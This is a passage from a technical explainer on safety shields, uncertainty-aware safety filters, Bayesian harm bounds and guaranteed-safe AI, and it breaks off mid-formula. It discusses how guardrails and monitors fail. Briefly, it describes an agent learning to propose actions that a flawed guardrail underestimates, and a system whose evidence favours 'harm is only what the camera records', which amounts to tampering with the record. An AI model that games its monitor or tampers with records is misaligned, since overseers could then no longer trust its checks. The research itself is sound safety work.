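Suppose the robot takes the detour 5,000 times without breaking anything. The 95% upper limit on the chance of a breakage is still 0.074% per trip. At that rate, the risk of at least one breakage could be as high as 3.6% over 50 trips, which is within the 5% limit. Over 1,000 trips it could be as high as 52%, and over an unlimited number breakage could be certain. A robust shield that has to guarantee safety forever must therefore reject even the detour, however many successful trips the robot has made.

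Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem with the common assumption that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.1%, 5,000 trips without a breakage are enough to rule breakages out at the chosen confidence, because the upper bound of 0.074% is below the minimum. If the minimum is 0.01%, the robot needs about 37,000 such trips. The designer has to justify the minimum from other knowledge, since the trials cannot establish it. If the detour breaks glass once in 100,000 trips, the assumption is false and the guarantee does not hold.

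Alternatively, the designer can list all possible transitions. Leaving one out has the same effect as leaving a constraint out of the specification. For example, if the list omits the transition in which the detour breaks glass, the detour's computed risk is zero.

### Learning while the shield is active

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples in a simulator, where breaking glass costs nothing. Without one, the system has to gather data while it works. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study this case, assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

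1. The system acts under the current shield and learns the task.
2. It counts the outcome of each action.
3. After a fixed number of episodes, usually 1,000, it estimates the probabilities again.
4. It computes a new shield from the estimates.

A robust shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones. If it blocks an action because the data are poor, the system never gets the data that would show the action to be safe. An optimistic shield uses the best value in each probability's range. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it.

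By default, Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield but let the system ignore it in a random 5% of steps and choose from all actions. Without this exception, the system missed better routes in two of their five tasks. However, the shield gives no protection during the steps when it is ignored.

They trained each version 100 times and calculated how often the final policy would fail. In a task with a safe road and a risky road that offered more reward, the unshielded policy failed in 40.1% of episodes and the shielded one in none. In another task, where the system had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. With a shield that was given the true probabilities, the failure rate was similar, at 4.5%, but the policy earned more than twice as much reward as it did with the adaptive shield.

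In an aircraft task, the adaptive shield's policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, despite a 5% limit. The other aircraft moved at random, so learning its behaviour took more data. Usually no action met the limit, so the shield had to allow the least risky ones. The robust assumption may have made this worse, because a familiar, moderately dangerous route can get a lower risk estimate than an unfamiliar one, and the shield then keeps the system on it. The default method also uses an estimator without a statistical guarantee, because it needs less data than one with a guarantee.

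The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the failure rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. In the task with two roads, the agent took the risky road with every lookahead of 75 steps or fewer and the safe road with every lookahead of 100 or more.

### Growing a safe region

A system can also start in a small region the designer knows is safe and enlarge it as data come in. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a region in which, from every state, some policy keeps the system inside for the next N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

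These methods use one set of data to propose a larger region and a separate set to certify it. Reusing the first set for certification would be misleading, because the proposal favours places that looked safe by luck. Suppose many routes each break glass 8% of the time, and the robot tries each of them 100 times. About 9% of them will show four breakages or fewer. A method that selects the routes with the best records will choose these, and checking them against the same records will make them look safer than they are. New trials would probably show a breakage rate closer to 8%.

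Certification evaluates the proposed region once, using cautious estimates from the new data. If every state passes, the shield adopts the region and the safe actions computed from the certification data. Otherwise it keeps the old region.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with a weak engine, which has to rock back and forth to climb a hill while staying within set limits on position and speed. They ran two learning algorithms 30 times each. With each algorithm, only 9 of the 30 runs stayed within the limits throughout training without the shield, and all 30 did with it. With the shield, the number of runs that ever reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield sometimes prevented the car from building up enough momentum.

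The guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on features the designer already knows, and it covers only N steps. The paper's algorithms are written for N = 1, so with ε = 1% the guarantee would allow a 63% chance of leaving the region within 100 steps. The certification data must also be independent of the region being tested, so the current learned shield cannot protect the runs that collect the data.

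### When the system cannot see its state

So far we have assumed that the system's current state is known. Suppose instead that the warehouse robot is in one of two identical-looking corridors, one with a stairwell to the left and the other with a stairwell to the right. A shield can handle this by tracking every state the system might be in and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. Here it would rule out going left or right, so the robot would have to go straight on or back.

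This method requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities, because it rules out failure altogether instead of limiting its risk. Its drawback is the number of possible sets of states, which exceeds a million for a model with only 20 states.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce this cost by dividing the model into overlapping parts and computing a shield for each one. At run time, an action must pass every part's shield. The table compares computing times for a maze with traps and for a task in which an agent has to intercept a robot:

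| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Shields for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, size 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Interception, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of allowed actions can reach a forbidden state, but this would also be true of a shield that allowed no actions. If the two corridors belong to different parts, and the only safe action is right in the first and left in the second, each part's shield allows one action but the combined shield allows none. A designer who needs recursive feasibility therefore has to check separately that the combined shield always allows at least one action.

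The proof also depends on the list of possible transitions. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsafe.

### When the failure labels are learned too

All these guarantees concern how the system moves between states, and they assume that the failure states are labeled correctly. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' theorem, for example, the 95% confidence covers the transition probabilities but not the labels.

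Suppose a camera and a classifier decide whether the robot has broken any glass. The shortcut breaks glass in 400 of 5,000 trials, or 8%, but the classifier misses half of the breakages and raises no false alarms, so it counts 200. The interval is again 3.5% to 4.6%, so the robust shield allows a route that exceeds the limit. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong value of 4%.

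If the designer has measured the classifier's errors, the shield can allow for them. For example, separate tests might show with 95% confidence that the classifier detects at least half of all breakages. The upper limit on the true risk is then 2 × 4.6%, or 9.2%, and the shield rejects the shortcut. Either interval could be wrong, so this limit holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.

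This correction works only if the classifier is as accurate on the shortcut as it was in the tests. The classifier may be worse at spotting hairline cracks, and the shortcut may cause mostly those.

Another option is to keep the classifier's uncertainty in the calculation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that work with noisy sensor readings instead of treating each action as definitely safe or unsafe. If a reading gives a 30% chance that the load is tipping, such a shield can make risky actions less likely without forbidding them. The probability has to be accurate, though, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about hairline cracks would cause errors in this shield too.

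Neither method helps with a harm that the safety rule doesn't cover. The shield calculates the risk of that harm as zero, no matter how many trials the designer runs.

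## Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Keeping a system away from situations it cannot predict can help protect against harms that nobody has listed. The robot that treats unmapped floor as forbidden does this. A robot that works from camera images has no map with blank areas, so engineers measure how uncertain its world model is about each step and add the states with the highest uncertainty to the failure set.

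Let F be the set of true failure states, L the set of listed failures and U the set of unfamiliar states. If the designer treats all states in L and U as failures when computing the safe set, the check is conservative as long as F lies inside L ∪ U. Every failure state missing from L must therefore be unfamiliar, and the uncertainty measure must flag it as unfamiliar.

### How a world model hides a hazard

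*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter of this kind. It extends the latent safety filter, which learns its value function from futures that a world model generates.

The first example is a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no recordings of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model generated a future in which the car drove into the rectangle, the car jumped to a safe place in the next image. A value function trained on such futures learns that driving there is safe.

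The image after the jump looks normal, so a detector that examines only the predicted state can miss the error. Seo and colleagues instead measure uncertainty about the current latent state and the action together. They compared two filters that used the same kind of density estimate to detect unfamiliarity. The filter that used only latent states wrongly classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 12% for the filter that also used actions.

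### Separating ignorance from randomness

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks data. Only the second kind, epistemic uncertainty, suggests that the model may be missing a hazard. To measure it, UNISafe uses an ensemble of five or ten neural networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve. The networks tend to disagree more where they have less data.

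UNISafe measures their disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The networks then agree that the outcome is random.

Suppose two networks predict that a block will end up in places 4 cm apart. If both curves have the same spread σ and their centres are a distance d apart, the formula simplifies to

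u = ln(2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))).

With a spread of 1 cm, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With a spread of 4 cm, the curves mostly overlap and u is 0.12. A measure based only on the distance between the centres would give the same value in both cases.

### Setting the threshold

UNISafe needs a threshold ε above which a step counts as unfamiliar. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the robot has never seen, so Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar recordings held out of training. They use conformal prediction, as *AnySafe* does to set its similarity threshold.

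Suppose a designer has nine such recordings and accepts a 20% chance of flagging a new recording from the same source as unfamiliar. The nine uncertainty scores, in order, are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.6. The method uses the score at position (1 − 0.2)(9 + 1) = 8 as its threshold, which is 1.5. A new recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so there is a 20% chance that it takes one of the last two and its score exceeds 1.5.

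A recording's highest uncertainty may be a fluke, and Seo and colleagues found that using it made the threshold too loose. For most tasks, they instead score each recording by the 95th percentile of uncertainty across its steps. In one simulated task they had 100 recordings and accepted a 5% error rate, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. A new recording of familiar situations then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold.

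### Combining the two kinds of failure

The threshold enters the value function through a combined margin,

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's margin, u is the uncertainty of the step that led to the state, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The combined margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the step was too uncertain.

In the earlier four-state example, the classifier wrongly gave the failure state C a margin of +0.5, so the filter approved a move to B, which leads only to C. Suppose the step from B to C has an uncertainty of 2.1, the threshold is 1.5 and κ is 1. The combined margin at C is then min{0.5, −0.6} = −0.6. The value of B is also −0.6, so the filter rejects the move to B. UNISafe therefore also avoids familiar states that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones.

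If even the fallback action would lead to a step above the threshold, Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot stop and ask a person for help. As with other methods that rely on stopping, the robot may already be somewhere it cannot stop safely.

### Experiments with UNISafe

In the main simulated task, a robot arm has to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

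| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe, uncertainty measured by variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe reduced failures by 21 percentage points compared with no filter. Successes rose by 14 points and unfinished runs by 7. The version that used the variance between the networks' central predictions had slightly fewer failures, but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished. The filter trained only on successes had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, and did little better than the plain latent filter. Labelled failures are therefore still useful even when the filter also avoids unfamiliar states.

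The trade-off between safety and finishing the task also depends on the task policy. For a policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% of runs but raised unfinished runs from 4% to 28%. The plain latent filter raised this policy's failures to 51%.

Two experiments with a simulated car tested how much UNISafe helps when failures are missing from the data. In the first, the training set contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. In the second, the data consisted of 1,000 expert drives that kept out of the unavoidable-failure set and 50 random drives. The plain latent filter wrongly classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, UNISafe's fallback policy kept the car safe in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the plain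 filter's policy. With 500 random drives, both filters classified states with a balanced accuracy of 97%.

In the last experiment, a real robot arm played Jenga and had to take a block from a tower without knocking the tower over. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses in this setup, but the replays included only failed attempts, so they don't show how often it would interrupt a successful one. The arrangement of the blocks was also nearly the same each time.

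### What the calibration guarantees

UNISafe's guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many hazards the filter misses or how often the whole system fails. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance about one component, because the failure classifier, value function and fallback policy can also be wrong.

Calibration would guarantee a limit on false alarms even if the uncertainty score were a random number unrelated to the situation, but the filter would then flag unfamiliar steps no more often than familiar ones. Raising the threshold also makes false alarms rarer, but in the first car experiment, raising it by 0.3 above the calibrated value increased the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 5% to 56%.

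To limit missed hazards, a designer has to calibrate the system on examples of hazards. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems that warn a driver or a robot operator of danger. About 20 examples of dangerous situations are enough to guarantee that a new one has at most a 5% chance of producing no warning. This probability is an average over possible situations, and the failures can be correlated. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee may reassure one driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but is less reassuring to a company whose whole fleet could fail to warn at the same time.

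Mootz and colleagues calibrated the three filters in their visual navigation task in the same way, setting the threshold at the 11th smallest of 598 hazard scores to limit accepted hazards to 2%. All three accepted about 2% of new hazards, but they rejected 16% to 32% of safe actions. The filter that used the ordinary world model's latent state met the limit overall, accepting 1.8% of hazards, but it accepted 15% of those caused by a block placed at random in the maze, because the encoder had discarded the block's position.

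This calibration requires recordings of hazards and assumes that new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Neither kind of calibration limits how often a filter misses a hazard unlike any in the data.

### Moving the threshold during operation

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), introduced by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leaves the failure set unchanged and adjusts how high an action's safety value must be. It repeats four steps:

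1. Predict the safety value Q of the action that the system is about to take.
2. After the next observation, use the Bellman equation to calculate an updated value R. Record the error max(Q − R, 0), which is positive only if the situation turned out worse than predicted.
3. Take a high quantile q of the errors so far, such as the level that 80% of them stay below.
4. Accept the task policy's next action only if its predicted value exceeds the usual threshold by at least q. Otherwise, use the fallback policy.

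The method also adjusts which quantile it uses. A parameter αₜ starts at a target rate α, and the filter uses the quantile at 1 − αₜ. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance q and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their car experiment. Each excessive error then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. If αₜ gets close to zero, the filter always uses the fallback policy and records no further excessive errors until αₜ recovers. In the long run, excessive errors therefore make up at most one step in five.

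Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this guarantee does not require the new data to resemble the training data. However, it applies to the learned safety value rather than to actual collisions. If the value function wrongly rates a hazard as safe both before and after the action, the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not claim that the fallback policy is safe. The limit on excessive errors also applies to all steps combined, so if the fallback policy acts half the time, these errors could occur in up to 40% of the task policy's steps.

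In a simulated car task, ACoFi had fewer steps with a learned safety value below the limit than a filter with a fixed threshold. Under random changes to the steering, the averages were 1.7 and 4.8 steps in runs of about 600. A harder task required a car to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles:

| | Steps below the safety limit, out of 1,000 | Steps using the fallback | Goals reached |
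|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, ACoFi had about three quarters fewer steps below the limit than the fixed threshold and reached no fewer goals. Both filters reached only about a fifth as many goals as the unfiltered policy. Steps below the limit are not collisions, so these results are weaker evidence about physical safety than the counts of fallen blocks in the UNISafe experiments.

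### New but harmless situations

Unfamiliar situations are often safe. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. After training the controller, they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. With many of these settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, yet the controller still kept the pole upright.

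UNISafe needed a manual exception for a harmless unfamiliar area. In the experiment with the circular obstacle, the car could avoid it by driving off the edge of the map, which was safe but absent from the data. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to remove the uncertainty penalty there. A designer can do this only after recognising that the area is harmless, and a robot that works from images may not have access to its true position.

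Measuring the model's uncertainty rather than visual novelty avoids some false alarms. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot continued. The robot halted when they changed the scene more drastically.

Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe could bring a robot arm to a standstill in a more complex simulated task, where the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they tested, but it often left the task unfinished. It classified so many states as unfamiliar that the fallback policy kept taking over.

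Lin and colleagues avoid penalising harmless novelty by predicting the safety margin directly and using adaptive conformal prediction to allow for errors. Their monitor needs a stated safety rule and an error-free map of the obstacles, so it cannot replace UNISafe for avoiding hazards that nobody has listed.

### Familiar situations that are dangerous

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. In Cao and Bansal's experiment with a slippery zone, UNISafe's uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi did not prevent the collision either, because its value function was consistent with the incorrect world model.

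Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated movement tasks to test world models of the type UNISafe uses. It compared the body positions the models predicted over 50 steps with those in the simulator. From unfamiliar starting states, the networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the position error kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards situations common in the training data, much as the car in UNISafe's example jumped to a safe place.

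UNISafe has some protection against this, because a safety value depends on the worst moment in a predicted future. If uncertainty exceeds the threshold at even one step, that future counts as unsafe, even if the uncertainty falls afterwards. However, Berger and colleagues also found that from familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew. A filter that checks each step separately would miss this gradual drift.

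A dangerous state can also look the same as a safe one. In an experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A latent safety filter that used only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used a thermal camera succeeded every time. The designers had listed overheating as a failure, but the colour images did not reliably show the temperature. An unfamiliarity test based on the same images would probably not have helped, because the training data already contained images of a pan on a hotplate.

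The problem is more basic when the specification omits the harm. Suppose a robot's training data include many recordings of it parking in front of a fire exit, and nobody has labelled this as a failure. The world model can predict the result accurately, so the networks agree and the filter allows the action. More such recordings would make the situation more familiar, so collecting data without labelling the harms can remove protection that the uncertainty term had provided by accident.

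UNISafe's networks can make different predictions about what will happen, but not about whether it would be harmful. A system would need several hypotheses about the safety rule itself to represent uncertainty about the fire exit.

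## Bounding the probability of harm when the safety rule is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that a system represent uncertainty about the safety rule by keeping many theories, each describing both how the world works and what counts as harm. The system then judges every action by a cautious theory that is still plausible given the evidence.

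The theories are like a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the correct member. It can instead act on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, which is at least as high as the correct member's. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the system has to decide when a theory is implausible enough to ignore.

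Unlike a probabilistic shield, this method does not require the designer to write down the safety rule. However, at least one of the theories must be correct, and the data must contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of producing such data to future work.

### Three theories about a fire exit

The system measures plausibility with Bayes' rule. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability, which it had before any data, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data that then arrived. Suppose the robot that parked in front of a fire exit has three theories about doing so again, and accepts at most a 5% probability of harm:

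| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This is ordinary floor space | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2. Parking here sometimes gets in people's way | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 3. The exit must stay clear | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The simplest check adds up the products, which gives the average probability of harm weighted by plausibility. The result is 0.068, so the robot may not park. But if theory 3 had a posterior of 0.05 and theory 1 had 0.65, the average would be 0.0435 and the robot could park, even though the probability of harm would still be 50% if theory 3 were right. Bengio and colleagues want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever theory that is.

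### A bound for independent data

Their Proposition 3.3 applies when all observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Let x be the situation and the proposed action, D the data, and H = 1 the event that harm occurs. The system picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, D). If τ* is the true theory, then after enough observations

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

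The proof has two steps:

1. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other.
2. The product for τ̃ is at least as large as the product for τ*. Since the posterior of τ̃ is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as large.

In the example, theory 3 has the largest product, so the check uses 50% and rejects the action.

The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose theory 3 is true but has a posterior of only 0.01 so far, while theories 1 and 2 have 0.6 and 0.39. Theory 2 now has the largest product, so the check uses 4% and lets the robot park. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for a robot, because its actions affect what it observes next.

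### A bound for data that depend on earlier actions

Proposition 4.5 drops the independence assumption. The system ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps I_α. If α < δ · P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

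P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ in I_α of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

at every step and for every action. This holds because the true theory rarely comes to look very implausible:

1. Consider the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which rises when the evidence counts against the truth. Such evidence is improbable under the true theory, and the calculation shows that the reciprocal never increases on average.
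2. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling when it did. The chance must therefore be at most 10%.
3. In general, the true theory's posterior stays at or above δ · P(τ*) forever with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Since α is below this level and all the posteriors add up to 1, the true theory stays in I_α. The maximum over the set is then at least as high as the true probability of harm.

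With α = 0.2, theory 2 stays in the set because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. Theory 3 drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The highest remaining probability of harm is 4%, so the robot may park. With α = 0.03, theory 3 stays, the maximum is 50%, and the check rejects the action.

If each theory has a prior of 1/3 and the designer wants 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), α must be below 0.033. Setting α = 0.2 would require δ above 0.6, so the theorem would guarantee less than 40% confidence. The check would also be more permissive than the simple average, which rejected the action.

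The required α shrinks as the number of theories grows. With 1,000 equally likely theories and the same confidence, α must be below 0.0001, so a theory with a posterior of one in ten thousand can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ · P(τ*) and so does not use the set. In the example, this gives 0.05/0.033, or about 1.5, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

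### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each payout is that average plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the expected average reward of the best arm, so the arms that pay most are also the most dangerous.

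Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent prefers arms with high expected reward. Before each step, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated probability of explosion is above a limit. If it removes every arm, the episode ends.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- One that knew the true theory had almost no deaths when the limit was low enough. With a limit of 10% per step it had many, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.
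- One based on the simple average had no deaths at low limits. At higher limits it died often and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- One based on Proposition 3.3 was very cautious, although its independence assumption is false here.
- One based on Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit, explosions eventually ended too many episodes early.

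With intermediate values of α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the guardrail in practice. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem provides a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001, and the guardrail is extremely conservative when α is close to 0.

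In a separate test without a guardrail, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually made the estimate too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

### The true theory must be among the candidates

If none of the robot's theories includes a rule that the exit must stay clear, the check cannot account for that rule, whatever the value of α. Using a set of theories is some progress, because the designer only has to treat a rule as possible instead of committing to it. But a person or a program that generates theories still has to come up with the rule.

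Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen when none of the theories a system considers is true. Suppose the system considers only two theories, for example that heads comes up 60% or 40% of the time. It will swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. If only one of the two theories predicted harm from an action, a check based on their average prediction would keep switching between allowing and blocking that action.

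*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the bound, argues that this premise cannot be checked independently. To confirm it, a designer would have to show that the system's theories describe the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm, which is the original safety problem. The critique adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the premise is false.

Bengio and colleagues describe a fallback for independent data. If the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior concentrates on the theories that are closest to it in predicting the observations. A theory can predict the observations very well and still be wrong about harm, so the critique is right about the guarantee. In practice, the check still works without the true theory if some theory in the set assigns the harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does.

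### Overcaution and computation

The theorems do not limit how many harmless actions the system will reject. For example, a theory might agree with the truth about everything until tomorrow, then predict that parking anywhere is harmful. Today's data cannot lower its posterior relative to the true theory's. If its prior is high enough, the robot will refuse to park anywhere tomorrow.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). In that paper, the agent can ask a mentor, and it considers a set of world models, adding the most probable first until their combined posterior exceeds a level β. In the fire exit example, β = 0.85 would keep theories 1 and 2, and β = 0.95 would keep all three.

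Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often such errors would occur in practice.

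The bound is also hard to compute. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, but a realistic system would need a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and finding the set I_α is harder still. The bound assumes exact values. If the network underestimates the harm of certain actions, an agent trained to get its proposals accepted may learn to propose those actions.

### Harm and recorded harm

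Suppose a camera records whether a warehouse robot breaks any glass. Under one theory, harm occurs when glass breaks, and under another, it occurs when the camera records a breakage. While the camera works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

Now the robot considers a route outside the camera's view, where it would break glass 30% of the time. The probability of harm is 30% under the first theory and zero under the second. If α is small enough to keep both theories in the set, the check uses 30% and rejects the route.

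If the robot uses the route anyway, perhaps because nobody realised that the camera didn't cover it, the data will favour the wrong theory. The first theory predicts recorded breakages on 30% of trips, but none are recorded. Starting from equal posteriors, ten trips reduce the first theory's posterior to about 0.03, because 0.7¹⁰ is 0.028. With α = 0.03, the theory that correctly describes harm drops out of the set. The theorem doesn't prevent this because it assumes that the true theory generates the data, and these data come from a faulty record.

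Bengio and colleagues conclude that the system could avoid a first act of tampering with the record if the true theory counts tampering as harm and α is small enough. This protection depends on the system foreseeing the tampering, and it may not hold once the record has failed.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Bengio and colleagues' harm bound belongs to a wider research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee relative to the other two. The bound could serve as a verifier that runs before each action.

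Critics of the programme object that such a guarantee covers the model rather than the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software engineers formally verified to be free of certain bugs. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach just moves the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers studied specific threats directly.

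*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as all its claims are true. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. This check is stricter than necessary, since it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

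The reply also recommends checking, a couple of steps ahead, that a simpler backup controller could still recover, much as model predictive shielding does. It says designers then don't need a complete definition of safety, which seems too strong. The check shortens the period the verifier has to cover, but "recover" still means staying out of some failure set, and that set can be incomplete.

The reply's other safeguard is a monitor that compares predictions with observations. It can reveal that the model is wrong, but not that a constraint is missing. The reply accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids.

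In 2024, the UK research agency ARIA hoped to use a programme in this area to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for formal modelling and verification, with run-time monitoring as an additional defence. One kind of specification it plans to support is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

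### Comparing an action with abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a similar comparison. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. Their guardrail estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, then calculates the increase in log-odds:

increase = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)),

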